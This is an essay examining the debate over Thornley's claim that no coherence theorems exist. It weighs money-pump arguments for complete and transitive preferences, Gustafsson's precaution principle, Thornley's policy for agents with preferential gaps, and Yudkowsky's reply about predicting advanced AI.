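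The dilemma also assumes that support must mean proof. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who joined the discussion on the EA Forum, pointed out that someone could make a more modest claim, that the theorems strongly hint that future AI systems will optimize utility functions and make this highly probable for specific reasons. He thought that if they spelled out those reasons, most of Thornley's arguments would lose their force. Yudkowsky argues somewhat like this in his essay, where he compares the theorems to many spotlights that all point at one structure.

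Partial results can together be good evidence for a claim that none of them proves, but they are weaker evidence when they all share the disputed assumption. Each of these theorems starts from a complete ranking or from numbers that already make everything comparable. The number of theorems is therefore little reason to think that an agent with gaps in its ranking would come to harm.

### The comparison with Arrow's theorem

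Habryka's best-known objection was an analogy with voting theory. Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions. For example, if every voter prefers one candidate to another then the group must too, and no single voter may dictate the result. Habryka said that he could use Thornley's reasoning to write a post called "there are no voting impossibility theorems", which would argue that Arrow's assumptions don't always hold and accuse everyone who had mentioned such theorems of an error. He said that people who work on voting would be justifiably annoyed by such a post.

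Sempere answered that the post would have a point if, for example, people were claiming that a deep core of the electoral process makes highly defective elections unavoidable as decisions get more important, and were citing first-past-the-post as their illustration. It would then be reasonable to ask whether Arrow's assumptions apply, since another system, such as approval voting (where people vote for as many candidates as they like), might work much better than the theorem had led everyone to expect. Sempere admitted that the analogy was imperfect, because approval voting is known to be a decent system and nobody has an example of a friendly AI.

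The analogy is a good objection to Thornley's title. Arrow's result is a voting impossibility theorem even though it has assumptions, and people can reasonably call von Neumann and Morgenstern's a coherence theorem too. But the analogy is a poor defence of premise 1, because premise 1 leaves out the assumptions. Arrow's theorem requires the group ranking to be complete. Without that requirement, a group can satisfy his other conditions by ranking one candidate above another only when every voter does. This would be a bad way to run an election, because it leaves most contested pairs unranked, but that is a separate argument about elections. It would still be wrong to claim there is a theorem that every method of combining rankings breaks one of Arrow's other conditions. Thornley makes the same kind of objection to premise 1. There may be good reasons to expect an AI to close its preferential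 gaps, but the theorem does not provide them.

### Whether a money-pump argument is a theorem

Thornley also distinguished theorems from money-pump arguments by writing that theorems need no substantive assumptions, while money-pump arguments depend on assumptions that may be false. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, called this distinction conceptually confused. Theorems typically have the form "suppose X, then Y", and he asked what X is if not an assumption.

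To make the point, he wrote down what he called a fairly boring money-pump theorem. An agent names the amount it would pay to switch from any possible world to any other, with a negative amount if it would want to be paid. The theorem assumes that nobody can profit by taking the agent through a cycle of switches. So if the agent would pay to go from a first world to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand money to return to the first. Otherwise, whoever sold it the three switches would profit. Yudkowsky's pizza customer breaks this rule by switching from onion back to mushroom for free.

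Thornley replied that X is the antecedent of a conditional, so it isn't being assumed. For example, "if James is a bachelor, then James is unmarried" is true whether or not James is a bachelor. Thornley accepted that Shah had proved a theorem but said premise 1 requires a different one, because Shah's rules out only circular preferences.

For example, suppose an agent would demand $5 to trade the egg for the album, and also $5 to trade the album for the egg. No trader can profit by moving it back and forth, so it passes Shah's test. Yet no pair of values for the egg and the album explains both prices, since an agent that valued them equally would swap for free. Shah thought his set-up had completeness built in because the agent has to name a price for every switch, but the prices it names can still reflect incomplete preferences.

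Thornley's distinction between antecedents and assumptions is correct, but it doesn't separate theorems from money-pump arguments. Anyone can turn a valid money-pump argument into a theorem by moving its assumptions into an "if" clause. "If an agent knows which trades are coming, ignores what it has turned down, and so on, then it will have complete preferences" could be a theorem. And anyone who uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to predict what a particular machine will do has to assert that the machine satisfies the axioms, which is as open to doubt as any premise about trades. The important difference is between a conditional statement, which mathematics can establish, and the same statement without its conditions. Premise 1 is the second kind of statement, however it is labelled.

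### Three claims under one name

Much of the confusion clears up if we separate three claims:

- The existence claim: there are theorems relevant to whether an agent is coherent.
- The domination claim: every agent that is not representable as an expected utility maximizer would follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.
- The prediction: sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

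Premise 1 is that theorems prove the domination claim, and the prediction is the coherence argument's conclusion. Lopez, harfe and, much of the time, Habryka defended the existence claim. Thornley told Habryka that he would have no problem with authors who made that claim.

Habryka was also defending the prediction. He found completeness quite reasonable, and he urged Thornley to describe a concrete situation that didn't seem very dumb in which a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system has incomplete preferences. Thornley said he was working on it. Such an example would count against the prediction, but the lack of one doesn't prove the domination claim. Thornley kept his focus on premise 1 and repeated that none of the cited theorems establishes the domination claim.

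Another commenter attacked the prediction from the opposite side, arguing that every bit of computation uses up a real agent's resources, so no real agent has complete preferences, and one that did would have to be "much bigger than the universe they live in". Someone else replied that nobody expects perfect coherence, only enough that people can't rely on an AI's incoherence to shut it down. Yudkowsky's reply matters more to Thornley's thesis than most of the others because, unlike these two commenters, he was arguing about what the theorems prove.

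Either the prediction or the domination claim could also be true without the other. *Revealed Rationality* proposes that developers use the axioms of representation theorems directly in training and penalize a model for violating them. If that worked, those models would behave like expected utility maximizers whether or not violations ever caused an agent any loss. Even if every non-maximizer is open to some loss, an AI might never become a maximizer because the situations that would cause the loss never come up.

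### What the quoted authors wrote

Thornley's appendix collects quotations as evidence that people have asserted premise 1, but Shah thought Thornley had misread them. Four of the quotations give mixed support for Thornley's reading.

A sentence in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* is the clearest case in Thornley's favour. Omohundro writes that, by the expected utility theorem of microeconomics, a system can always represent its preferences with a utility function unless it has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources for no benefit. This is the domination claim, but the theorem he attributes it to contains nothing about losing resources.

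Katja Grace's sentence also contains the domination claim, worded more carefully than most versions. She wrote that if you don't maximize expected utility you will make strictly worse choices by your own lights, at least in some situations, "though they may not arise". The quoted passage describes coherence arguments as establishing this claim but does not mention a theorem, so it isn't evidence that she thought mathematicians had proved it. Sempere had a different objection, that her sentence is false because it ignores the resources maximizing requires. When he polls people for the consistent scores that the method needs, they give him inconsistent ones, and good scores take a lot of work to produce. An agent has not chosen badly if it forgoes a better strategy because working it out would take more resources than following it would gain.

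The Arbital page on coherence theorems defines them as theorems that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in way X "or else penalty Y happens". This is close to Lopez's preferred broad definition and doesn't support Thornley. The page's list of examples helps Thornley more, because it includes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Cox's theorem, neither of which has a penalty.

The remaining quotation comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth's review of Yudkowsky's essay. It also attributes the domination claim to theorems, hedged only by the word "roughly".

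Shah defended these authors by arguing that nobody can put a theorem into English without losing something. Many of a theorem's conditions are hidden in definitions, as some were in his own example, and a writer has to choose which ones the audience needs. He thought it unreasonable to call a sentence an error just because it leaves out a condition. He would have been much more sympathetic if Thornley had only advised researchers to highlight completeness. Thornley replied that authors who had meant the complete class theorem could easily have included the condition, and probably wouldn't have cited Cox and Savage as well.

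Thornley accepted Shah's English description of a theorem, which said that an agent with complete and transitive preferences that avoids dominated strategies must be representable as an expected utility maximizer. But the agent that uses dollars only to break ties between equal numbers of lives meets those conditions, and no single real-valued utility function represents it. So even this description, written to repair premise 1, was missing a condition. Shah can take this as proof that such slips are innocent, but it also supports Thornley's advice to check the theorem before relying on a summary of it.

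By 22 February, two days after the essay appeared, Shah had conceded that on Thornley's definition there are no coherence theorems, although he thought the definition "pretty weird". He said that they now seemed to agree on the facts, and that the remaining question was whether people had been making a major error. He still denied that any such error had gone uncorrected for a decade, since he and others had criticized the assumption that an AI will have preferences of the required kind. Thornley granted that a reader could have inferred that premise 1 was false from what Shah, Wentworth and others had written about agents with incomplete preferences, but said he had not seen anyone point it out.

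Wentworth had come very close in the same review, where he observed that an idealized financial market doesn't throw away resources but is not, in general, equivalent to an expected utility maximizer. He called this "a pretty big red flag" for the known theorems, traced the problem to their hidden assumption that the system has no relevant internal state, and guessed that the real coherence theorem had not yet been discovered.

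## The money pump for completeness and the policy that avoids it

An agent with a preferential gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album has no utility function. A defender of the coherence argument still has to show that this gap can leave the agent worse off. The usual attempt is a pair of trades that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. The fullest treatment is in Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a short book defending the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as requirements of rationality. As Thornley points out, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so they depend on this money pump too.

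### Two trades and a lost dollar

Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg with a dollar less A−. The agent strictly prefers A to A−, but it has a preferential gap between A and B and another between B and A−. It starts with the egg and knows that it will face at most two choices:

1. Keep the egg, which ends the trading, or swap it for the album.
2. After a swap, keep the album, or pay a dollar to swap it back for the egg.

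The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it may well make the first swap. It doesn't prefer the album to A− either, so it may make the second. Making both swaps is a dominated strategy, because the agent ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less. An agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album would have refused the second swap, because the lost dollar would make A− worse than the album.

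Gustafsson requires the agent to know about all the offers from the start, because losing to someone who knows more than you do is no sign of irrationality. He also lets it use backward induction, which means predicting what it would do at later choices and taking that into account at earlier ones. This is enough to save Yudkowsky's pizza customer from the trades described earlier. The customer can see that he would swap onion for mushroom at the end, so accepting onion really means accepting mushroom. He prefers pineapple to mushroom, so he stops at pineapple, having paid a penny for a slice he likes better. (Gustafsson has another series of trades that catches circular preferences even when the agent looks ahead.)

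Looking ahead helps less with the egg and the album, because the agent's preferences don't settle what it will do at the second choice. But for the same reason, they don't compel it to lose. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. The two-trade pump is non-forcing, since the agent could keep the egg, or keep the album, without going against any preference. He concedes that non-forcing pumps are implausible as exploitation schemes, because the trader might end up having merely exchanged an album for an egg.

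### A policy for agents with gaps

Thornley proposed a policy that removes any chance of losing the dollar. If the agent has previously turned down an option X, it will not choose any option that it strictly disprefers to X. An agent that swaps the egg for the album has turned down A. It strictly disprefers A− to A, so it refuses the second swap and ends up with the album. If it refuses the first swap, it ends up with the egg. Either way it keeps its dollar, and the policy never requires it to act against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to the album.

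Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against a strict preference. His proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what trades are coming, and can reason by backward induction.

1. If Q and R were both strictly worse than P, the agent would foresee this and take P. So if it goes on, at least one of them is not strictly worse than P.
2. Suppose the policy then made it act against a strict preference. The policy would have to rule out one option, say Q, for being strictly worse than P, and leave only R, although the agent strictly prefers Q to R.
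3. The agent strictly prefers P to Q and Q to R, so by transitivity it strictly prefers P to R.
4. Q and R are therefore both strictly worse than P, which contradicts step 1.

He says the proof is easy to generalize to larger trees. One way to see why is to list every outcome the agent could reach. If the list is finite and the agent's strict preferences are transitive, the list must include at least one outcome that is not strictly worse than any other. The agent can pick such an outcome and make the choices that lead to it. None of those choices goes against a strict preference, because no alternative leads to anything strictly better. If several outcomes qualify, with preferential gaps between them, the agent can pick any of them.

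The assumptions about foresight and reasoning are there for the same reason as Gustafsson's. If an agent loses a dollar because it didn't know what was coming or couldn't think it through, Thornley would blame its knowledge or reasoning, not its preferences.

### Trading only for something better

John Wentworth had already suggested a simpler rule in *Why Subagents?* (2019). As Thornley describes it, an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. An agent following this rule never swaps the egg for the album, so the two-trade pump never starts.

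Thornley found a variant in which this rule fails. The second offer is A+, the egg plus a dollar, in exchange for the album. Wentworth's agent still refuses the first swap, because it doesn't prefer the album to the egg. It finishes with A, the egg alone, when it could have had A+, so refusing every trade is dominated here.

Read literally, Thornley's policy permits this mistake but doesn't require it. At the first choice the agent hasn't turned anything down yet, so the policy allows it to keep the egg. It might do so because it has no preference between the egg and the album, and it expects that if it swapped, it would keep the album when offered A+. To avoid dominated strategies in every case, the agent must also count what it is turning down now, including every outcome it could still reach. It would then see that keeping the egg means turning down A+.

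This extended policy still never requires the agent to act against a strict preference, because the agent can always aim for an outcome to which it strictly prefers no alternative. Thornley's claim that his policy makes an agent immune to "all possible money-pumps for Completeness" seems to hold only with this extension.

### A pump that forces the agent's hand

Gustafsson used the non-forcing pump to derive a principle of caution, then built a second pump that exploits agents who follow it.

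The derivation starts with an agent that makes both swaps and so pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson takes that sequence of choices to be irrational. He argues that if the agent's beliefs and preferences are not themselves irrational, at least one choice in the sequence must be, since an agent can only act one choice at a time. He doesn't think it can be the second swap. By then the original egg is out of reach, and the agent doesn't prefer the album to A−. The fault must lie in the first swap. And since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent happens to do afterwards, the first swap was irrational even if the agent then keeps the album. (In 2016 Gustafsson had argued that the first swap would be fine in that case, but he came to think it implausible that future events should matter in this way.)

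He calls the resulting rule Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Roughly, it forbids trading X for a choice between a worse version of X and something the agent doesn't prefer to that worse version. An agent that follows the rule keeps the egg and avoids the two-trade pump.

Suppose the agent owns the egg and knows that a trader will make up to four offers. Accepting an offer ends the trading, and refusing it leads to the next one. If the agent refuses all four, it keeps the egg for free.

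| Offer | If the agent accepts, it ends up with | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The egg, a dollar poorer (A−) | Must accept |
| 2 | The egg, two dollars poorer (A−−) | Either |
| 3 | The album (B) | Must accept |
| 4 | The album, a dollar poorer (B−) | Either |

The agent always prefers more money, but a difference of a dollar or two doesn't settle its choice between the egg and the album. To get gaps that persist when the price of either option changes, Gustafsson assumes that if a gap persists when one option is made slightly worse, it also persists under some slight worsening of the other.

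The agent reasons backwards. At the fourth offer it has no preference between the egg and B−, so it might choose either. At the third offer, refusing could leave it with B−, which is worse than the album, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the album. Precaution therefore requires it to take the album. That makes the second offer a choice between A−− and the album, and again it might choose either. At the first offer, refusing could leave it with A−− and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to A−. So precaution requires it to pay the dollar at once, even though it could have kept the egg for nothing. If the gaps are robust enough, Gustafsson adds, a trader can string many such games together and demand a large sum at the start.

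An agent that follows the extended policy doesn't pay. If it reached the fourth offer, it would already have turned down the free album, so it would refuse to pay a dollar for it. If it reached the second, it would already have turned down A−, so it would refuse A−−. So at the first offer, the agent can see that refusing will leave it with the free egg or the free album. It no longer has any reason to be cautious, and paying the dollar would mean turning down the free egg for a worse version.

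### Why avoid a choice you control?

The commenter MichaelStJules found the precaution principle unintuitive because it requires the agent to avoid a situation in which it could make itself worse off, even though the agent fully controls what it does there. In the four-offer game, the agent could keep the egg throughout or switch to the album without violating any of its preferences.

He also argued that precaution at the third offer makes sense only if the agent is certain to choose B− at the fourth offer or prefers the album to every gamble between the egg and B−. The agent is free to keep the egg at the fourth offer, so it isn't certain to choose B−. And a gap between the egg and the album can extend to gambles involving them. Suppose someone has no preference between apples and bananas. It would be odd if they had to prefer a banana to a gamble that almost certainly yields an apple, just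 because the gamble carries a tiny chance of a slightly worse banana. That chance could decide the matter if they were indifferent between the fruits, but it need not if they have a preferential gap. MichaelStJules suspected that the principle appeals to people because they treat gaps as if they were indifference.

He suggested thinking of a gap as indeterminacy about which option is better. If we suppose throughout the four-offer game that either the egg or the album is better, the agent ends up with the better one. If we suppose that they are equally good, it ends up with one or the other. It doesn't pay in any of these cases.

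This objection works best against an argument from risk. Gustafsson gives such an argument for a broader version of precaution, though he calls it "slightly less conclusive". His main derivation makes no assumption about how likely any choice is, and anyone who rejects it has to deny one of the principles it starts from.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz had challenged the principle that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. In his example, an agent is torn between two complete rankings, one that puts the album above both versions of the egg (A and A−) and one that puts it below both. The first swap makes sense on the first ranking and the second swap on the other, but both rankings put A above A−, so the sequence is a mistake on either. Gustafsson replied that the example as stated relies on an agent that doesn't look ahead, and that the irrationality of a whole sequence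 can't guide the agent at any particular moment. Thornley's policy seems to answer the second point, because an agent that remembers turning down the egg can use that memory to guide its choice when A− is offered.

### What rationality requires and what an AI will do

Thornley denies a different principle, the one that implies the second swap is rationally permissible. Under this principle, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach. Gustafsson defends it by arguing that missed opportunities are sunk costs. Having paid for a ticket is no reason to sit through a bad concert, and likewise, having once had the chance to keep the original egg is no reason to refuse the second swap, because by then that chance is gone.

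The comparison isn't perfect. Sitting through the concert is foolish because you would rather be somewhere else, but an agent that keeps the album because it once turned down the egg isn't giving up anything it would rather have.

Gustafsson recognizes this difference. Near the end of the book he considers six ways an agent might escape money pumps by being resolute, which means sticking to a plan. He rejects one because it has the agent choose against its preference at the moment of choice. The pizza customer would do this if he had resolved to refuse every swap. But under what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, an agent follows its plan only as long as it doesn't prefer to abandon it. This approach is close to Thornley's policy. Gustafsson accepts that his earlier objection doesn't apply to the approach, and that his money pump for Completeness would fail if rationality required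 it. He begins his answer by saying that if you don't prefer to follow the plan, it's hard to see what would be irrational about abandoning it.

That answer may suit his purposes. He wants to show that preferential gaps are irrational, so it matters whether a rational agent is permitted to take A− at the second choice. If it is, he can reason about a rational agent that might do so. But the coherence argument is about what machines will do, and what a machine might do depends on how it works, not just on what rationality permits. For example, it may be rational to take either of two roads home, but if you know that someone always takes the same one, you can predict which it will be.

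Thornley therefore says that the coherence argument needs an amended version of separability: the choices that advanced AI is disposed to make won't depend on parts of the tree it can no longer reach. This is false of any advanced AI that follows his policy. He thinks it is easy to see why an AI might follow it, since the policy protects the agent from the pump and never requires it to act against its preferences. This doesn't prove that an AI would adopt the policy, but anyone who uses the pump to predict that advanced AI will have complete preferences has to show that it wouldn't, and Gustafsson's defence of separability doesn't address this.

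Gustafsson imagines an agent that is certain it would keep the album at the second choice, because it has a fixed rule for cases where it has no preference. He holds that making the first swap would still be irrational. Even if he is right, a trader would get no money from this agent, so whether an agent is irrational is a separate question from whether it can be exploited.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on an online forum, takes separability to mean that agents have no memory. That goes a little too far, because an agent can remember the egg and still think it irrelevant to what it should do now. But an agent that ignores what it turned down will behave much like one that has forgotten it.

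### Bad luck and unforeseen trades

Thornley's proof also relies on the unlisted assumption that no chance events occur between choices. In September 2023 a commenter described a case where this matters, and Thornley changed the policy.

Suppose ticket X gives a 50% chance of $10 and ticket Y a 50% chance of $20. The agent turns down X and takes Y, which loses and becomes worthless. Someone then offers to exchange Y for a ticket like X but with a $9 prize. The agent strictly prefers the new ticket to Y. But it strictly prefers X, which it turned down, to the new ticket, so under the original policy, it must refuse. The proof doesn't rule this out because Y was better than X when the agent chose it and became worse only after the draw.

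Thornley agreed that the policy should apply only if no uncertainty has resolved since the agent turned down X. With this restriction, his agent can take the $9 ticket. It ends up with a worse version of something it could have had because it was unlucky, and Thornley didn't think this put pressure on it to revise its preferences.

The correction is looser than it needs to be, because some uncertainty is nearly always resolving. If the agent swaps the egg for the album and then learns tomorrow's weather, the corrected policy, taken literally, no longer stops it from paying a dollar to get the egg back. The commenter preferred a procedure in which the agent first rules out options based on its preferences, then applies the original policy to the rest. The agent would rule out the worthless ticket in the first step and take the $9 one. It would still refuse A−, because its preferences don't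 settle the choice between A− and the album, so the original policy applies.

Another commenter, Signer, asked whether an agent with gaps would do better to become indifferent instead, since indifference seemed to work better when the agent doesn't know what trades are coming and no worse when it does. Thornley replied that complete preferences don't protect an agent from surprises either. Suppose an agent with complete preferences turns down A because it expects a choice between A− and A+, then finds that the choice is between A− and A−−. It takes A− and has followed a dominated strategy because its beliefs were mistaken.

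This shows that complete preferences are not a full defence, but Signer claimed only that they are a better one, and his second example supports him. The agent first chooses between A− and B−. If it takes A−, it then chooses between A and B−, and if it takes B−, it then chooses between B and A−. An agent that is indifferent between A and B strictly prefers A to B− and B to A−, so it always ends up with A or B. An agent with gaps in its preferences could end up with any of the four. Gustafsson uses much the same arrangement in one of his pumps. If the agent knows the whole tree, the extended policy also leads it to A or B. For example, an agent that started with A− knows that it passed up the chance of B, so it won't take B−. Without that knowledge it might take B−, a loss that indifference would have prevented.

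Moving from rationality to prediction lets Thornley reject separability, but it also weakens his reason for assuming that the agent knows what trades are coming. An agent that loses money because it didn't foresee a trade may not be irrational, but repeated losses might still lead a capable AI, or the people training it, to remove the gaps in its preferences. While discussing a money pump for transitivity in the comments, Thornley said he had become less convinced that it is reasonable to assume agents know trades in advance when predicting how advanced AI will behave.

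Another commenter pointed out that the policy uses memory that an agent might put to better use. They also doubted that it would help against opponents who don't respect property rights, since a sheep can't escape a wolf by turning down the option of being eaten.

### Whether an AI would keep its gaps

Harfe, who had objected to the essay's title, also doubted that an advanced AI capable of much self-reflection would have incomplete preferences. An AI choosing between the egg and the album would put some effort into working out which was more valuable, Harfe argued, since computation takes few resources and the choices that matter for AI safety usually have high stakes. Harfe expected the answer to come from learned heuristics and reflection, not from an instruction to flip a coin, and found it unnatural that an AI would choose A over B half the time and A+ over B half the time, but A+ over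 A every time.

Someone replied that humans are general intelligences and have preferential gaps, so such an agent is possible. That is true, but harfe was questioning whether such an agent is likely. Harfe's coin-flipping AI is also only one example of an agent with a preferential gap. An agent that follows Thornley's policy might instead always keep the album after giving up the egg, which raises the question of whether its preferences are really incomplete.

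Gustafsson also thinks preferential gaps are irrational, but he distinguishes them from comparisons you haven't made yet. On his account, you have a gap between two options if you would rank neither at least as high as the other when you compared them. He gives the analogy of a calculator, which doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers but has a method for working it out. Some of the gaps that harfe expects reflection to close would be unfinished comparisons, not gaps in Gustafsson's sense.

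Other gaps in the AI's preferences might remain even after it had thought as hard as it could about the egg and the album. Harfe gives no particular reason to think that a clever enough agent could find an answer to every comparison. But an AI might also form a new preference while thinking, as people sometimes do when they have to choose, and Thornley's policy would not prevent that.

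## Yudkowsky's reply: adding money pumps to the complete class theorem

Yudkowsky joined the discussion on 28 February 2023, eight days after the essay appeared. Many earlier commenters had argued about what to call the theorems, but he tried to supply the missing theorem. He quoted Thornley's objection that the complete class theorem, Wald's result about undominated policies, assumes complete and transitive preferences, and replied, "Cool, I'll complete it for you then."

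### The combined argument

With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, its policy is undominated only if it maximizes expected utility for some prior. This is the complete class theorem as Thornley describes it.
2. If an agent's preferences are not transitive, a trader can lead it to a sure loss. His example is the pizza customer's circle again, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and a penny paid for each swap.
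3. If an agent's preferences are not complete, a trader can also lead it to a sure loss. Whenever the agent can't compare two goods, the trader swaps them in whichever direction helps to close a cycle. The agent has no preference, so it doesn't object.
4. So any agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy.

Yudkowsky said that this gave him at least one coherence theorem, so he declared that Thornley's thesis that there are none was false.

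If the first three steps are true, the fourth follows. Yudkowsky also grants, at least for the sake of discussion, that the complete class theorem can't establish the conclusion alone, so his argument depends mostly on the two money pumps.

Wald's proof requires numerical payoffs, which a complete and transitive ranking doesn't supply, so the first step of Yudkowsky's argument also needs money pumps for Independence and Continuity, which neither man mentioned. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson claims to have compelling pumps for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but not for Continuity. The nearest substitute involves an agent that will pay a penny to escape a risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion. That may be foolish, but the agent gets a lower risk in return, so it hasn't suffered a sure loss.

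### Acyclicity and transitivity

Thornley first answered that Yudkowsky had mistaken acyclicity for transitivity, an error he had also found in Omohundro. Preferences are acyclic if there are no options X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ such that the agent strictly prefers each one to the next and also strictly prefers Xₙ to X₁. If an agent strictly prefers each option to the next, acyclicity only forbids it from strictly preferring Xₙ to X₁, while transitivity also requires it to be able to compare the two.

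Suppose a machine compares two flats only if they are less than a mile apart, in which case it prefers the larger. Flats A, B and C stand in that order along a straight road, each 0.6 miles from the next, with A the largest and C the smallest. The machine prefers A to B and B to C. But A and C are 1.2 miles apart, so it has no preference between them, and adding a penny to either wouldn't give it one. Its preferences are acyclic, because it never prefers a smaller flat to a larger one, but they aren't transitive, because it doesn't like A at least as much as C.

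Yudkowsky's penny cycle doesn't work on this machine, because the machine will never pay to go from A to C. The trader needs the money pump for completeness to get the machine back to C. Gustafsson (2022) likewise covers acyclicity, completeness and transitivity in separate chapters, in that order.

The penny cycle can also fail against agents that look ahead, like the pizza customer who foresees the later swaps and stops at pineapple. But a different arrangement of trades can still exploit him. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) explain in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that a pump against agents who use backward induction had existed for two decades. They thought it relied on an implausible assumption about how far such an agent would keep trusting its own rationality, so they proposed a simpler pump.

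In a pump of this kind, the customer already has the onion slice and knows that he will get up to three offers. The first is to pay a penny and keep the onion, the second is to swap it for pineapple, and the third is to swap it for mushroom. Accepting any offer ends the trading. At the third offer he would take the mushroom, which he prefers to onion. Knowing this, he would take the pineapple at the second offer, because he prefers it to mushroom. So he pays the penny at the first offer, because he prefers onion to pineapple even at that price. He could have kept the onion for free by refusing all three offers.

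One commenter asked why the customer should give up his circular preferences, since he loses only because he also prefers not to waste money and could drop that preference instead. Someone replied that money pumps are better understood as engineering arguments about which preferences survive in a hostile environment. An agent with circular preferences about being near apples, bananas and carrots might walk between them forever. It could learn to enjoy the walk, but an agent happy to use its time and energy that way would be a weaker competitor for resources.

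### Two pumps for broken chains

A commenter called quetzal_rainbow tried to show that a failure of transitivity is enough for a pump even without an obvious circle. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between A and C. The original prices were in dollars, but pennies work equally well:

| Trade | Agent now has | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C | 0 |
| Pays a penny for B | B | −1 |
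| Pays a penny for A | A | −2 |
| Receives a penny to take C | C | −1 |

The agent is indifferent between A and C, so an extra penny is enough to make it accept the last trade. It then holds what it started with, minus a penny.

Thornley called this a nice point and accepted that it rules out this kind of intransitivity. The pump works because the agent's preferences are circular once money is included. The agent prefers A to B, prefers B to C plus a penny (since it will pay a penny to go from C to B), and prefers C plus a penny to A.

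quetzal_rainbow added that Thornley's policy, which forbids choosing anything strictly worse than an option already turned down, wouldn't help here. That isn't quite right. The agent gave up C at the start, and C less a penny is strictly worse, so the policy forbids the last trade. But refusing it means keeping A less two pennies, when the agent would strictly rather have C less one. Thornley had promised that his policy would never make such a demand only for agents whose strict preferences are transitive.

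The machine choosing between flats avoids quetzal_rainbow's pump, because an extra penny doesn't make it prefer C to A. Another commenter, DaemonicSigil, proposed a pump for this case. The agent first chooses between A and C. It has a preferential gap between them, so it should sometimes choose C. It then pays a penny to move to B and another to move to A, which it could have had for nothing at the start.

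Thornley answered that an agent aware of the offers would reason backwards. It would see that choosing C leads to A minus two pennies, compare this with A for free, and reliably choose A.

He skips a step in his calculation. At the middle choice, paying for B means ending up with A less two pennies, and the machine has no preference between that and C. It might therefore choose C at the start and stay there. But if it follows Thornley's policy, it won't go on to A less two pennies after turning down A for free, so it finishes with A or C and keeps both pennies.

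This defence relies on the agent knowing its trades in advance, an assumption Thornley had come to doubt for advanced AI. He admitted that DaemonicSigil's pump seems to work without that assumption, so maybe there is reason to expect such an AI to have transitive preferences after all. He said "maybe" because of opposing considerations, which Adam Bales was discussing in a paper then in progress.

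The admission weakens his view of transitivity more than his view of completeness. Suppose the machine takes C and only then learns that it can trade C and a penny for B. It strictly prefers B less a penny to C, but it also strictly prefers A, which it turned down, to B less a penny. It must either refuse the trade, against its preference, or accept it and end up with something worse than A.

An agent with gaps but transitive strict preferences can't get into this position as long as it can keep what it has. If it preferred A to the new offer, and the new offer to what it held, it would prefer A to what it held and so would already have taken A. In the earlier examples, the surprises that hurt such an agent all removed the option of keeping what it had.

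### Paying to have fewer options

DaemonicSigil saw a problem even when the agent knows every offer. Suppose A now costs a penny at the first choice, and C still comes with the two later upgrades. By Thornley's reasoning, the agent still takes A, since losing one penny is better than losing two. But if A and C were both free and there were no upgrades, the agent would sometimes take C. Charging for A and adding options after C therefore makes the agent always pick A, so it seems to be paying to take options away from itself.

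Correcting Thornley's backward induction does not remove the puzzle if C comes with only one upgrade, to B for a penny. The machine would certainly accept that upgrade, so it is really choosing between A less a penny and B less a penny, and it pays for A.

Thornley found the behaviour weird and was inclined to call it irrational. But he pointed out that it isn't dominated, because the agent doesn't settle on an option in either game when it strictly prefers another available one. DaemonicSigil replied that paying to avoid options looked enough like domination to be a reason to keep the transitivity axiom.

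This is a disagreement about what counts as a defect. If the coherence argument relied on avoiding everything that looks irrational, it would need a new defence of its second premise, that advanced AI will avoid the fault in question. Thornley didn't pursue the point. He thought there were probably no money pumps for transitivity, but mainly wanted to defend the claim about completeness. DaemonicSigil then conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it picked a utility function at random before each game.

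### The swap the agent is supposed to accept

Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends mostly on his money pump for completeness. If that pump worked, it would rule out the machine's gap between A and C, and the trader could generally turn the remaining failures of transitivity into circles by adding a small enough sum of money, as in quetzal_rainbow's example.

Yudkowsky gave the pump only two sentences, ending with "I don't expect you'll be objecting, right?" But an agent can object. Suppose it starts with flat C, pays a penny to swap it for B and another to swap B for A, and the trader then offers to swap A for C at no charge. Accepting would leave the agent with C again, but two pennies poorer. It has no preference between A and C, so it can refuse without going against any preference, and under Thornley's policy it will.

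Other commenters made the same point more informally. One said they wouldn't object to swapping things they were indifferent between, but definitely might if the things were incomparable. Another observed that someone can have no preference between two goods and still prefer not to be money-pumped. Yudkowsky assumes that an agent with no preference between two things will accept any swap between them. That is false of an agent that remembers what it gave up, so his combination is not the counterexample he said it was.

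Yudkowsky asked how the policy avoided the theorem's conclusion, and added that "we care about domination, not representability at all". Thornley repeated that the theorem doesn't apply to incomplete preferences. He also asked Yudkowsky to expand on the remark about representability, since an agent can't be an expected utility maximizer, or appear to be one, unless it is representable as one.

The remark is puzzling as a defence of the coherence argument, whose conclusion is about whether agents can be represented as maximizing expected utility. It makes more sense as an expression of doubt that Thornley's agents could achieve much, a doubt Yudkowsky raised next.

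### The rock

Yudkowsky wrote that one could say the complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock because a rock has no preferences, and he asked how Thornley's argument was any different. He also asked where the "powerful, future-steering thing" was that nobody could view as Bayesian (roughly, as having probabilities and maximizing expected utility) and that was not dominated.

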